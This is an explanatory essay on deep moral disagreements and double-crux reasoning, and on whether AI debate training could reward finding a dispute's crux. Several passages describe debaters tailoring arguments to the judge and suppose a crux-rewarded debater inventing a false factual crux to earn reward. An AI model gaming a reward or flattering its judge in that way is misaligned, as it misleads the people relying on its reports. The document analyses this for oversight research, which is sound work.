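# Deep Disagreement and Moral Disputes Without a Crux

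## What is a crux, and why reward finding one?

A moral disagreement is a dispute about what someone ought to do, or about what is good or bad. Many such disputes are partly about facts, and they shrink or end once the parties learn those facts. Others seem to continue even after the parties have shared all their knowledge and arguments, because they start from different basic principles. Philosophers call these deep disagreements, and Robert Fogelin argued in 1985 that rational argument cannot settle them. They have recently become relevant to AI training because one idea for training AI systems to argue is to reward them for finding the point on which a dispute depends, and a deep disagreement may have no such point.

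Two parents might disagree about whether a middle school should require uniforms. Both want less bullying, and neither cares much about anything else in this dispute. One thinks uniforms reduce bullying because they hide which children are rich, and the other thinks they don't reduce it. If the school district tried uniforms in half its schools and counted the bullying incidents, one of the parents would have to change their mind.

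Now suppose a woman has promised to keep a secret and then learns that keeping it will let a third person come to serious harm. Two of her friends argue about what she should do. They agree on what she promised, on how bad and how likely the harm is, and on what breaking her word would do to everyone involved. One thinks that preventing serious harm outweighs keeping a promise, and the other disagrees. It is hard to name a fact they could look up to settle this. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, met the same problem when they checked moral dilemmas with logic software. The software could confirm that no action fulfilled both duties, but their encoding could not express that one duty outweighs the other.

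### Cruxes and double cruxes

A crux for a person is a question whose answer would change what they believe about the matter in dispute. LessWrong's *Double-Crux*, an entry on a forum about reasoning, gives a simple example. Two people disagree about whether a lake is safe to swim in because one of them believes there are crocodiles in it. Either would change their mind if they learned they were wrong about the crocodiles. Whether the lake has crocodiles is therefore a crux for both of them, which is called a double crux.

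A question can easily be a crux for only one side. Suppose a woman favours tighter gun laws because she believes they save lives, while her opponent thinks people have a right to own guns and no evidence about deaths would change his mind. If the laws turned out to save nobody, she would come over to his side, but if they did save lives, the two would still disagree.

The technique comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. Duncan Sabien, then an instructor there, published an account of it in January 2017. His post, which CFAR hosts, gives a formal definition. One person believes A and the other believes not-A. They look for a second statement, B, that they also disagree about, such that the first person would give up A if B proved false and the second would give up not-A if B proved true.

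For these two people, then, A is true if and only if B is. A commenter on the forum's copy of the post, *Double Crux*, asked how B could explain anything if it was merely equivalent to A. The best answer is that the equivalence holds only for these two people, given everything else they believe, and that B should be easier to check. Sabien asks for a B that is more concrete and more discoverable than A. Without that requirement, the definition would be nearly empty. For example, the answer to "Does preventing serious harm outweigh keeping this promise?" would change the mind of one friend or the other, but the question only restates their dispute.

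Sabien's procedure has five steps. First, the parties find a disagreement, which can be a flat contradiction or a difference in confidence (one thinks a claim 60% likely, the other 90%). Second, they operationalise it by defining their terms and replacing the general claim with a test case, such as whether a particular school should require uniforms next year. Third, they look for double cruxes, either by writing down their own cruxes separately and comparing lists, or by saying aloud what would change their minds. Fourth, in a step Sabien calls resonating, they imagine B settled each way and ask themselves whether they really would change their minds. Fifth, they repeat the process, since the first B is often still too vague and they may need a C and a D before they reach something they can research.

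In a later handbook chapter, also titled *Double Crux*, Sabien counts the search as successful once both parties accept the same if-then statements, even if neither concedes. The parents succeed when they agree that the school should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying, and should not if they don't. Sabien calls the technique tentative and says it has not yet been formally studied.

The post also lists prerequisites: humility, good faith, curiosity, and confidence that almost any well-defined question has a clear-cut answer, however hard to find. The last causes trouble in ethics. Another commenter objected that Sabien's own example, school uniforms, doesn't meet this condition, because the answer depends mostly on what one means by "should". A reply in the thread said that people use "should" as a rough paraphrase of something more definite, which the parties ought to spell out. The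 parents can do that, but the two friends may have nothing further to spell out. Sabien noticed something similar, writing that for some people and some topics a position quickly starts to feel "un-break-downable". He treats this as a difficulty of introspection and offers tips for getting past it, such as making predictions when asking "why?" yields no more answers.

### Debate as a way of training AI

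Sabien complains that in ordinary argument, people who want to win have a reason to hide their cruxes. Someone might bury the point that matters among ten others and let the opponent waste an hour on those. AI debate, the best-known scheme for making AI systems argue, also rewards winning.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, wanted a way for people to supervise AI systems whose answers are too hard to check unaided. Their game goes like this:

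1. Two AI agents receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent said the most that was true and useful.
5. The game is zero-sum: one agent's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to make its own win as likely as possible.

In their example, two agents debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. They continue until one agent has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. An agent that switches to a new answer partway through loses. The scheme depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, honesty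 is the winning strategy, and the judge can follow one contested line of argument without weighing everything about both places.

Debate can turn up a crux. In a 2018 talk on debate, Askell imagined two agents advising her on which bicycle to buy. One points out that the red road bike is easier to ride on the local hills, and the hills matter so much to her that the other agent can't make any true point that outweighs them. The first agent has found the consideration that decides the matter for Askell, the judge, though it need not be a crux for anyone else.

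A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers that together determine how likely it is to produce any given text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes one or more answers, and a person or a program scores them. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. After many rounds, the model becomes good at whatever earned high scores, whether or not its designers intended it. If judges give higher scores to confident prose, the model learns to write confidently. In debate, the judge provides the score. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a set-up in which a judge who is 75% confident in debater A's answer gives A a small positive reward and B a small negative one.

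### What a win is worth on a moral question

Researchers can use an answer key to check how often the winning side is right in debates on factual questions, but the dispute about the promise has no such key. Both debaters can avoid saying anything false, and the verdict then mostly reflects how the judge already weighs promises against harm. A model trained on such verdicts learns to infer the judge's priorities and appeal to them. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions. They also wondered whether argument would sway judges whose moral sentiments were wrong to begin with.

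There is a decent defence of rewarding wins, but only when a single judge is deciding for herself. Askell's bicycle question is about what she wants, so her verdict is the best evidence anyone could have of the answer. If the aim is an AI that acts on its user's values, perhaps persuading the user is the right target in ethics too. But when two people disagree and a third person judges, the loser learns only whose side the third person took. Askell also worried that debate would amplify the flaws of judges below some threshold of rationality and goodness.

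The limited evidence so far supports the doubters. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, measured which side each model favoured on moral and other subjective questions. They found that models tended to argue for whichever side suited the judge's description rather than the side they favoured. They did not train the models, but a reward for winning would presumably strengthen this tendency.

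De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a model, Gemma-4 4B, on 156 dilemmas from nineteenth-century novels. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments and compared them in pairs, and winning arguments earned more reward. The model became more decisive: on ambiguous scenarios, swapping the order of the two options reversed its verdict 14.3% of the time before training and 6.6% after. Its judgment did not improve to match. It sided with whoever was telling the story about as often (45.3% before, 44.0% after), accepted the user's framing more often (5.2% before, 7.5% after), and became less accurate at picking the moral of a fable (56.5% before, 53.4% after). This was one small model judging its own arguments, with a single run per configuration, so the results may not carry over to human judges. But they are what we would expect if arguing well and judging well are different skills.

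### Paying for the crux

A crux reward would reward a debater for identifying a crux rather than for winning. In the uniforms dispute, a debater that says "this comes down to whether uniforms reduce bullying, and here is how you could find out" would earn the reward, whichever parent's side it had been arguing. The scorer needs to know how far each parent would change their view on learning whether uniforms reduce bullying, but doesn't need to know the right answer to the moral question. Existing formulas can turn those changes into a score.

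Debaters would then have an incentive to reveal the crux instead of hiding it, since a debater that buried the point about bullying under ten others would get a lower reward. By contrast, the instructions to debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) make winning the primary objective and forbid conceding, so anyone who followed them would do very badly at double crux.

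The idea has not been developed far as a training method, although several of its parts exist. Anthropic noted in a 2023 progress update that some versions of debate had the judge focus on a single crux, but left this out of its own version. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told AI advisers to look for the crux and let them change sides, which raised the accuracy of weak judges to 62.1%, from 49.2% under ordinary debate. They prompted the advisers rather than training them, and used exam questions with known answers.

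Other researchers have measured how well models find cruxes, and the results are poor. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) scored models' proposed questions by how far the answers moved prices on a prediction market. The strongest models tested, including GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that picked moments at random. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict which questions their own forecasts would disagree on, and the models did worse than a random shuffle. Newer models may do better. These results are a reason to train the skill, and not to accept a model's claim about what the crux is without checking it.

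*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports reinforcement learning with debate, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recommends rewarding critics for falsifiable checks over generic disagreement, which is similar to a crux reward. In ethics, the Oxford Uehiro blog describes ADEPT, in which AI personas with fixed ethical stances act out a committee meeting to bring out arguments that a single verdict would hide. But as of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a system that learns from a crux reward on moral questions, so claims about how one would behave are predictions.

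### Belief and attitude

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* places the twentieth-century American philosopher among the founders of emotivism, the theory that ethical words express approval or disapproval, much as "Hooray!" does. Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two people disagree in belief when they hold incompatible views about how things are, and in attitude when one favours something that the other opposes.

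Most ethical arguments involve disagreement in both belief and attitude, but attitudes matter more. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Chapter Summary*, a study guide to Stevenson's essay on the subject, attitudes determine which beliefs are relevant to a dispute, and the dispute counts as settled only when the attitudes no longer conflict. Science can usually settle the disagreement in belief, and attitudes often change as a result, but people who agree completely about the facts may remain opposed.

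The parents disagree in attitude towards uniforms because they disagree in belief about bullying, so a trial in the schools would address both disagreements. The friends have the same beliefs about the case but still disagree in attitude. One can use this distinction without accepting emotivism. A philosopher who thinks there are moral truths will say that the friends hold different beliefs about a moral truth, but can still grant that no observation will show which friend is right.

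Double crux suits people like the parents. In his handbook chapter, Sabien argues that if two moral and intelligent people disagree, they must have different underlying beliefs, since otherwise they would already agree. In the chapter's examples, those beliefs can include principles about what is right, but the method works by turning them into something the parties can investigate. A crux reward also assumes that there is a question whose answer would move the parties, since it is given for finding one. A debater that investigated the friends' dispute and truthfully reported that it had no crux would earn nothing. It would do better to claim that the dispute depends on whether broken promises erode trust between friends, which is a clear factual question that a psychologist could study, even though neither friend would change their mind over the answer.

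## What makes a disagreement deep?

Whether the two friends who argue about the promise have a deep disagreement depends on which definition we use. Philosophers disagree about what underlies such disputes, and their definitions have different implications for whether any question could still change the parties' minds. Nearly all of these definitions start from the same short paper.

### Framework principles and forms of life

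Fogelin (1985), in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, begins with an argument that works. A man says he is taking a certain road so that he can pick up the fish last. His companion tells him to go to the supermarket last instead, or the ice cream will melt. The man objects that traffic that way is terrible at this time of day, and the companion replies that it is Saturday. This reply can end the argument because the two share many beliefs and preferences that neither needs to mention. They know the same streets, and they both want frozen ice cream and fresh fish.

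In what Fogelin calls a normal exchange, people also share ways of settling disagreements. Two baseball fans who disagree about which player hit more triples last year can check the record book. Fogelin argues that the vocabulary of argument depends on this shared background. For example, to call someone pig-headed is to accuse him of resisting reasons that he would accept if he had less at stake. The accusation makes no sense if he never accepted that kind of reason.

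Fogelin thinks a disagreement is deep when the parties lack the shared background that argument requires, even if they still appear to be arguing. Both parties may be unbiased, consistent and rigorous, and still disagree after answering every ordinary criticism of their arguments. Shouting doesn't make a disagreement deep. Neither does failing to resolve it, because one party may simply be dense or stubborn, which an impartial spectator could confirm.

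Fogelin describes the source of deep disagreements in two ways. He first says that they come from a clash between framework principles, which he calls framework propositions. These are principles that someone uses to judge reasons but doesn't hold on the strength of further reasons. One of his examples is abortion. Two people can agree about when a fetus's heart starts beating, when its brain waves appear and when it could survive outside the womb, and even that human life is sacred. They may still disagree about the moral status of the fetus, and he thinks that neither biology nor a moral rule about persons can settle who is right.

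Fogelin doubts that people can make progress by stating the hidden principle and arguing about it directly, and this leads him to his second description. Someone who says that a fetus is a person may believe that an immortal soul enters it at conception or soon after, and may believe that because of a religious tradition based on revelation and faith. The claim rests on a whole system of beliefs that support each other, along with ways of acting and thinking. Fogelin calls this a "form of life", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein.

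*Fogelin's Theory of Deep Disagreements* (Lavorerio, 2019) argues that people with such different systems also disagree about what counts as an argument. If a friend tells you to see a doctor because your mole has changed colour, you recognise that she has given you a reason, even if you don't go. If she tells you to go because Mars is in retrograde, and you don't believe in astrology, you won't think she has given you a reason. Similarly, one party to a dispute about abortion may read the Bible to find out what is right while the other talks to women who have had abortions, and each may think the other is looking in the wrong place.

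People who disagree deeply don't have to disagree about everything. Fogelin imagines someone who thinks it impious to conserve natural resources because the second coming is near, but who is an expert on short-term leases. He also doesn't claim that deep disagreements are common.

Neither of his descriptions quite implies that a deep disagreement has no crux. Suppose one person would accept abortion if she learned that a fetus is not a person, and another would oppose it if he learned that it is. The question of personhood then fits Sabien's formal definition of a double crux, but it fails his further requirement that the question be easier to answer than the original one, because the two people accept no common way of answering it. Personhood also isn't a crux for everyone. Someone who supports access to abortion because women should control their own bodies might not change her mind on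 learning that the fetus is a person. If the parties differ in whole systems of belief, a single crux is even less likely, because other beliefs support each one, and someone who loses one can usually repair the rest. But a long series of answers might gradually weaken the system.

### Hinge commitments

Fogelin took much of this from *On Certainty*, a collection of Wittgenstein's last notes. Wittgenstein observed that people can doubt some things only if they don't doubt others, as a door can turn only if its hinges stay put. A historian who questions the date of a battle takes for granted that the Earth existed at the time. A hinge commitment is something that people must take for granted in this way for doubt and argument to be possible. Most are banal, such as that one has hands or that the Earth has existed for more than a few minutes.

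Duncan Pritchard explains deep disagreements as clashes between people with different hinge commitments, such as a religious believer and an atheist. *Deep Moral Disagreement and Unthinkable Possibilities* (Caprioglio Panizza, 2025) lists Pritchard's four marks of a hinge commitment. People are as certain of it as they can be, their commitment to it is visceral and unchosen, they usually show it in what they do and rarely state it, and rational considerations don't affect it.

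People often argue about a hinge without mentioning it. *What is Deep Disagreement?* (Ranalli, 2018) describes two neighbours, Henry and Richard. Henry thinks the Earth is at most 6,000 years old because he reads the Bible literally, and Richard, an atheist, thinks it is far older. They might argue about the age of a particular rock. Two geologists doing the same would be having an ordinary disagreement about minerals, but Henry and Richard are really arguing about the age of the Earth. An AI debater looking for a crux could propose the rock's age, since a laboratory can measure it. The result wouldn't change Henry's mind if he thinks, as he does in one version of the story, that evil forces are using dating methods to deceive people.

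Whether a question about hinges could be a crux depends on the theory of hinges. If reasons have no effect on hinges, it seems that no such question could be a crux. Ranalli contrasts Pritchard's view with that of Crispin Wright, who thinks that people have a default right to trust their hinges even without evidence. On Wright's view, two people could in principle reason from hinges that they both have a right to trust.

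Pritchard's own view also leaves some room for hinges to change. Wee (2025), in *Concept-formation and deep disagreements in theoretical and practical reasoning*, points out that for Pritchard a person's hinges cannot conflict with her other beliefs. A flat-earther who gradually learns about eclipses and satellite navigation may therefore give up her conviction that the Earth is flat. But no single lesson need have been a crux for her, and if asked beforehand what would change her mind, she could have sincerely said that nothing would.

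### Principles that people can only defend in a circle

Michael Lynch and Klemens Kappel hold that deep disagreements are disagreements over fundamental epistemic principles. An epistemic principle is a principle about how to form beliefs, for example that one should trust one's eyes. It is fundamental if nobody can show that it is true without already relying on it. To check whether your eyes are reliable, for instance, you would have to look at something. In Ranalli's account of Lynch and Kappel's view, Richard believes that the fossil and historical record is the most reliable guide to the distant past, while Henry believes that the Bible is. Each can defend his principle only by appealing to the source he trusts, so each begs the question against the other.

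Lynch adds the condition that no further principle that both parties accept would settle the matter. With that condition, a deep disagreement has no usable double crux by definition. Ranalli objects that the definition shouldn't decide in advance whether people can resolve deep disagreements. He thinks that is an open question, and that anyone who says people can't resolve them needs to argue for it. Without the condition, the theory implies only that Henry and Richard can't argue each other out of their fundamental principles without going in a circle. They might still share some other principle that bears on the age of the Earth.

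The theory fits moral disagreements badly. Ranalli considers the principle that persons have moral status. Two people might both think that moral intuition is the most basic way to find out what is right and still disagree about this principle because their intuitions differ. They agree about how to find moral truths, so it is hard to see how a clash of epistemic principles could make their disagreement deep. Similarly, the two friends can agree about what counts as evidence and still weigh a promise differently.

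Ranalli considers widening the theory to cover all fundamental normative principles, including moral ones, but this makes it harder to say what "fundamental" means. Someone may accept a moral principle because it strikes her as self-evident, and her opponent may reject it for no reason at all. Neither is arguing in a circle, yet their disagreement could be as deep as any other.

### No method that both accept

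Melchior (2023), in *Rationally irresolvable disagreement*, finds both hinges and fundamental principles too unclear to use in a definition. Philosophers became interested in deep disagreements because the parties seem unable to resolve them rationally, so he starts from that feature instead. On his account, a disagreement between two people is rationally irresolvable if no method available to them that both consider a proper way to investigate the question would bring them to the same view.

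The method doesn't need to be good. If both parties trust a crystal ball, they can resolve their disagreement by consulting it, because Melchior is concerned with what is rational by the parties' own standards. In his account, each party believes what they think the evidence supports, and neither lies or hides what they know. Like Fogelin, he can set aside stubbornness, because people who accept a method and then ignore its result are failing by their own standards. His focus on the parties' standards also explains how other philosophers can say that deep disagreements are resolvable. There may be a conclusion that a creationist and a scientist both ought to draw from the evidence, but they won't both draw it while they disagree about what counts as evidence.

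Melchior tests the idea by changing the case of the creationist and the scientist in three ways. In one variant, the creationist accepts a single geological method and would let it override the Bible. The two apply the method and agree that the Earth is several billion years old. In another, the scientist accepts that one passage of the Bible can override scientific evidence, so they read the passage and agree that the Earth is 6,000 years old. In the last, both trust a religious leader who is also a trained geologist, and they believe whatever that person reports.

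Almost all of the differences between the two remain in each variant. The creationist still has her religion and the scientist still relies on science for nearly everything else. But Melchior thinks their disagreement about the age of the Earth was never deep, because they could easily end it. If he is right, two people can have very different world views without disagreeing deeply about a given question, and a debater would need to find only one shared source to resolve it.

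Of the definitions so far, this one comes closest to describing a dispute without a crux. If both parties accept a method for finding the age of the Earth, then the question of what result it gives is a double crux. Conversely, if they have a double crux and agree on how to answer it, they have a method that both accept. A rationally irresolvable disagreement is therefore one without a double crux that the parties agree on how to answer. One side may still have a crux of its own. In the dispute over gun laws, for example, only one party thinks that counting deaths would settle the matter.

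It is less clear when a method counts as available. Two people who would both trust a certain expert, but have run out of petrol on the way to see her, don't have an irresolvable disagreement in any interesting sense. The case is harder when there is a decisive experiment that nobody can perform yet, because the parties have a crux but can't get an answer to it. Melchior leaves open exactly where to draw the line. He does hold the parties' standards fixed, however. If one of them moved to the other's country and slowly absorbed its ways of thinking, they might come to agree, but he would still call the original disagreement irresolvable.

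The two friends seem to fit this definition, since neither can name anything they could consult.

### Values as topic and as structure

Philosophers built many of these theories around disputes about evidence, such as the one over the age of the Earth. In 2023 Pritchard instead proposed that people in a deep disagreement are arguing about a topic of existential importance to them, one that is pivotal to their values and their view of the world. This would explain why they find it hard to give way, but a dispute this important can still have a crux. For example, someone can care enormously about whether God exists and still be able to say what would change her mind.

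Caprioglio Panizza agrees that values are central to deep moral disagreements, but she argues that they belong to the structure of a disagreement rather than its topic, because they determine what each party can accept as a reason. The topic of the abortion debate is whether society should permit abortion. Both sides accept that human life has value and that people's control over their own bodies does too. But someone for whom human life at every stage is a hinge won't count a woman's distress at having a child as a reason for an abortion. He may have great sympathy for her and still not see how her distress bears on the question.

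Values of this kind also put some outcomes beyond consideration, and Caprioglio Panizza thinks this is what makes a moral disagreement deep. Each party demands something that is unthinkable to the other. Opponents of abortion can imagine a country that permits it, since many of them live in one, but they cannot see it as a country that anyone could rightly choose. People on the other side feel the same about a country that bans it. In her view, anyone who even weighs the reasons for such an outcome admits that it might be good, and nobody can admit that while holding the value as a hinge.

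Only some disputes about abortion are deep. Laws set limits anywhere from 6 to 24 weeks, with various exceptions, and many people are arguing about what the limit should be. Caprioglio Panizza thinks deep moral disagreements are rare. She also warns that people call things unthinkable for effect or to win votes.

On her account, the two friends' disagreement is probably not deep. Their dispute is about weight, and she treats such disputes as ordinary when the parties can look for a shared principle to guide the weighing. Neither friend needs to find the other's choice unthinkable. But they may still lack a crux, because they can look for a shared principle and fail to find one.

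The reverse can also happen. Caprioglio Panizza suggests that people in a deep moral disagreement could ask whether the outcome they dread would really destroy what they value. Someone who rejects every time limit on abortion because she thinks it would end women's control over their lives could look at how women live in countries with limits. Someone who thinks that legal abortion teaches a society to hold all life cheap could look at how such societies treat the old and the sick. Either might find a crux this way. These questions wouldn't help a person for whom a single abortion, or a single forced pregnancy, already violates the value. Caprioglio Panizza also claims that weighing the outcome is itself a violation, and if so, it is hard to see how anyone could consider the questions with an open mind.

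### Different concepts of fairness

Wee thinks that people in a deep disagreement use the same word for different concepts. Some concepts, such as "evidence" and "fairness", are so basic that nobody can reason about a large part of life without them. People need the concept of fairness to work out what they owe each other. Nobody can justify such a concept without relying on it. For example, any argument about what is fair already relies on some idea of fairness.

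Wee's moral example is affirmative action, which Fogelin also used. A policymaker thinks fairness is mainly about giving individuals equal opportunities, and a politician wants quotas for university places. If the politician says equal opportunity is the right ideal but the country hasn't reached it yet, the two may only disagree about strategy. If he says equal opportunity is always a tool the powerful use to keep their advantages, Wee thinks they may have a deep disagreement, because his concept of fairness excludes what is central to hers.

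For Wee, one sign that a disagreement is deep is that one side excludes a whole kind of evidence. Another is that the difference spreads to other subjects. Two scientists can disagree about how much weight to give to reports of individual patients and still have the same concept of evidence. A vaccine sceptic may take as her model of good evidence a few children who first showed signs of autism soon after a vaccination. If she then dismisses all the statistics, which find no difference in autism rates between vaccinated and unvaccinated children, her concept of evidence differs from the scientists'.

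In Pritchard's picture, people with different hinges start from different convictions but reason from them in much the same way. Wee objects that they may also reason differently, in which case even very good evidence may not persuade them.

Wee expects the problem to be worse in ethics. The concept of causation starts from things everyone can see and feel, like scraping and digging, and scientists can refine it by experiment. No experiment can show whether a concept of fairness is the right one. He notes that most people will fairly quickly judge the vaccine sceptic's concept of evidence to be weaker than the scientist's, but will hesitate to say the same about an opponent's concept of fairness.

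If this is right, two people can agree on their crux and be no closer to resolving their dispute. The policymaker and the politician could both accept that theirs depends on whether quotas treat applicants fairly, but each would answer that question by a different standard. Wee doesn't think they are stuck forever. The policymaker might change her mind after studying her country's history of oppression at length and meeting its victims, and the politician might change his after people who lost out under the quotas had questioned him repeatedly. Each would be moved by something closer to an experience than to the answer to a question, and might not have been able to name it in advance.

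### Is the term worth keeping?

"Deep disagreement" has so many definitions that the term may not be useful. Melchior prefers to talk about rationally irresolvable disagreements, and treats clashes over hinges or epistemic principles as varieties of them. His term has the advantage of a clear definition, but it also covers some disputes that few people would call deep, since two people might reject each other's premises on one subject without differing systematically. He therefore suggests using "deep" only for the systematic cases, if at all.

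Melchior concedes that critics may accuse him of getting the explanation backwards, because they want the depth of a disagreement to explain why the parties can't resolve it. Telling two people that they can't resolve their disagreement because they share no method seems to describe their problem more than explain it.

Defenders of the older term also point out that people called disagreements deep long before philosophers did, usually when large groups had argued long and heatedly about something important. They see the philosophers' definitions as attempts to explain such disputes, and think these don't have to compete. Some deep disagreements may come from different hinges, others from different concepts, and a few from bias alone, just as hearing loss has several causes and doctors have a name for each kind.

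That seems a sensible way to treat the big public disputes, but the everyday meaning of "deep" is a poor guide to which disputes lack a crux. It includes how heated a dispute is, which Fogelin set aside at the start. Two friends who quietly disagree about one promise would hardly count as having a deep disagreement in the everyday sense, although there seems to be nothing they could consult to settle it. Meanwhile, a decades-long public quarrel might depend on a fact that nobody has checked.

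## Can argument settle a deep disagreement?

Fogelin's case against settling deep disagreements by argument goes roughly like this:

1. People can settle a dispute by argument only if they share enough beliefs, preferences and ways of resolving disagreements.
2. People in a deep disagreement don't share enough of these, because their framework principles clash.
3. They can't make up for this by arguing about the framework principles themselves.
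4. So argument can't settle a deep disagreement.

Fogelin goes further and concludes that no rational procedure can settle a deep disagreement. Turner and Wright, in *Revisiting Deep Disagreement*, separate this radical claim from the modest claim that argument can't settle one, and defend only the modest claim. For example, someone who can't follow a biologist's argument that all living things share an ancestor needs a course in biology. Taking the course may end the disagreement rationally by a means other than argument.

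In *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, Henderson (2020) distinguishes two readings of Fogelin. Epistemologists usually take him to mean that framework principles are by their nature beyond argument, and scholars of argumentation that the parties lack common ground. A good reply to the first reading can fail to answer the second, because even if people can argue about any principle, two of them may still have no shared premises to argue from.

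### Can people argue about framework principles?

Fogelin's main example besides abortion is affirmative action. Opponents say quotas help some people who never suffered discrimination and burden others who never gained from it. Supporters answer that the discrimination targeted a group, so that group has a claim against the group responsible. Fogelin thinks the dispute comes down to whether groups can have moral claims or only individuals can, and he doesn't see how anyone could settle that.

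Feldman, in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, replies that people often reason about whether groups have moral claims. They work out what would follow if groups did, compare the idea with similar ones and answer objections to it. Some of them change their minds. If framework principles were beyond reason, none of those changes could be rational, and Feldman sees no reason to believe that none of them are.

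Feldman considers three ways of defending Fogelin. One is that both parties may be reasonable because each has evidence the other lacks. Feldman answers that the parties could share their evidence, and that even someone who can't convey hers can say she has it, which gives the other party some reason to take her view seriously.

Another defence is that the same evidence can reasonably support different conclusions. A history of harm to a group is a reason for quotas only to someone who thinks groups have moral claims. Feldman says the two sides can then discuss which conclusions the evidence supports. If they find that both responses are reasonable, he doesn't see what either could still be rejecting in the other's view. His argument is less convincing when the dispute is about what to do. Each of the two friends could grant that the other is being reasonable about the promise and still want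 the woman to do the opposite of what the other recommends.

The last defence is that framework principles cannot be rationally assessed. Feldman says that in that case neither party has any reason to prefer their own principle, and both should suspend judgment.

Feldman's reply seriously weakens the claim that framework principles can't be argued about, but he says much less about how an argument over them is supposed to end. He considers a disagreement rationally resolvable if some arguments and evidence *should* bring the parties to agree, whether or not they would. A crux depends on what would actually change someone's mind, so a dispute could be resolvable in his sense and still have no crux.

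### Suspending judgment

Feldman's own example is a disagreement about who won baseball's 1955 World Series. One person's encyclopedia names one team, and an equally good source names the other. Both people should suspend judgment until they learn more. Feldman counts this as resolving their disagreement, though not the question of who won, because they no longer believe different things. He would say the same about whether groups have moral claims if the evidence turned out to be neutral. On this view, every disagreement has a rational resolution.

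Feldman's answer, that both people can give up their certainty, seems too easy. Suppose one person is certain that groups have moral claims and another is certain that they don't. If both give up their certainty, Henderson points out, they agree only that groups either have moral claims or don't, which they could have agreed on at the start. They could also have given up their certainty on first learning that they disagreed, before either had offered an argument. Henderson thinks Fogelin was asking whether argument can give people more common ground, and Feldman's answer doesn't address that.

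Feldman can say that the parties have made some progress, because each has learned that their view rested on a principle with little support. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't help much if they have to decide whether a university should have quotas.

The difficulty is worse for the woman who promised to keep a secret. She can suspend judgment about whether preventing the harm outweighs keeping her word, but she still has to choose, because doing nothing means keeping the secret. Feldman accepts that people have to act and governments have to adopt policies, but he still thinks suspending judgment can be the right attitude. He is probably right about belief, since the pressure to act isn't evidence for either side.

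People often act sensibly without knowing which option is right. A driver who doesn't know which of two roads leads home can take the one that would waste less time if it turned out to be wrong. The woman deciding whether to keep her promise can't easily do the same, because she would have to compare how bad it would be to break it wrongly with how bad it would be to keep it wrongly. That is very close to the question on which she has just suspended judgment.

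It is also unclear whether people can suspend a preference. In an endnote, Fogelin says that deep disagreements can also come from differing preferences, and that this may make them even harder to resolve. Feldman's method asks whether the evidence supports a proposition. If the friends differ mainly in attitude, in Stevenson's sense, they could both stop believing that they know the answer and still favour different choices.

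### What an equal's disagreement should do to your confidence

Feldman's case for suspending judgment rests partly on his view of disagreement between epistemic peers, people who are roughly equally well informed and equally good at judging the matter. Henderson quotes Feldman's principle that when a peer who shares your evidence rejects a claim, the rejection is itself evidence against the claim.

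The standard example, from the philosopher David Christensen, is a group of people who work out their shares of a restaurant bill and get different answers. Suppose two friends, a man and a woman, disagree about whether each owes more than $40. Each is right about such things 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Before she hears his answer, she should be 80% confident in her own. The chance that she is right and he is wrong is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, and the chance of the reverse is the same. Once she learns that they disagree, her confidence should therefore fall to 50%.

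How far her confidence should fall depends on how reliable she thinks he is. If he were right only 60% of the time, the two chances would be 0.32 and 0.12, and she should be about 73% confident. If he did no better than a coin toss, she would learn nothing from his answer and should stay at 80%.

Not all philosophers accept that people should give way to their peers. Hitchcock (2020), in *Deep disagreement as intellectual colonialism*, lists the main positions. Feldman recommends suspending judgment and Christensen recommends lowering one's confidence, while Thomas Kelly and Catherine Elgin recommend keeping one's original view. Harvey Siegel thinks that, as a general rule, one should count the other person's disagreement as part of the evidence, but that the right response otherwise depends on the details.

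In a deep disagreement, people may not be able to agree on who their peers are. The friends at the restaurant can check each other's arithmetic, but Richard uses fossils to judge how reliable Henry is about the distant past, while Henry uses the Bible to judge Richard. Each will conclude that the other does badly on such questions and will therefore see little reason to become less confident.

This reasoning would let a crank dismiss everyone who disagrees with him, so it must be incomplete. Feldman would say that Henry and Richard should ask whether they have any good reason to prefer their own standards, and become less confident if they have none. That seems fair, but whether they have a good reason depends on an argument about standards, which is what they couldn't settle. The mere fact that they disagree then gives them little reason to become less confident.

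Feldman's principle is more of a problem for the two friends who disagree about the promise. They agree about most moral questions, and each has probably relied on the other's judgment before, so neither can easily say that the other is bad at ethics. But a friend's having usually agreed with you doesn't show that they were right, and nobody can check moral answers the way one can check a bill. Both friends should probably be less confident. This would bring their credences closer together, although neither would have learned anything new about promises or harm.

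### How much do people need to share?

Lugg's *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic* (1986) was one of the first replies to Fogelin. Lugg points out that people have argued about abortion and quotas for years, some of them at a very high level, so the conditions for argument must exist. The parties share a great deal, though not enough to settle the issue yet.

Lugg thinks Fogelin has the order backwards, because people mostly reach shared beliefs by arguing and needn't start with them. They can fall back on neutral ground, but they can also reveal hidden strengths in their own view or hidden weaknesses in their opponent's. He concedes that nobody can settle the dispute over quotas now, but he thinks people may well settle it later, and that both sides have been moving towards a position they can live with. However, people can live with a compromise without changing their minds about who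 was right.

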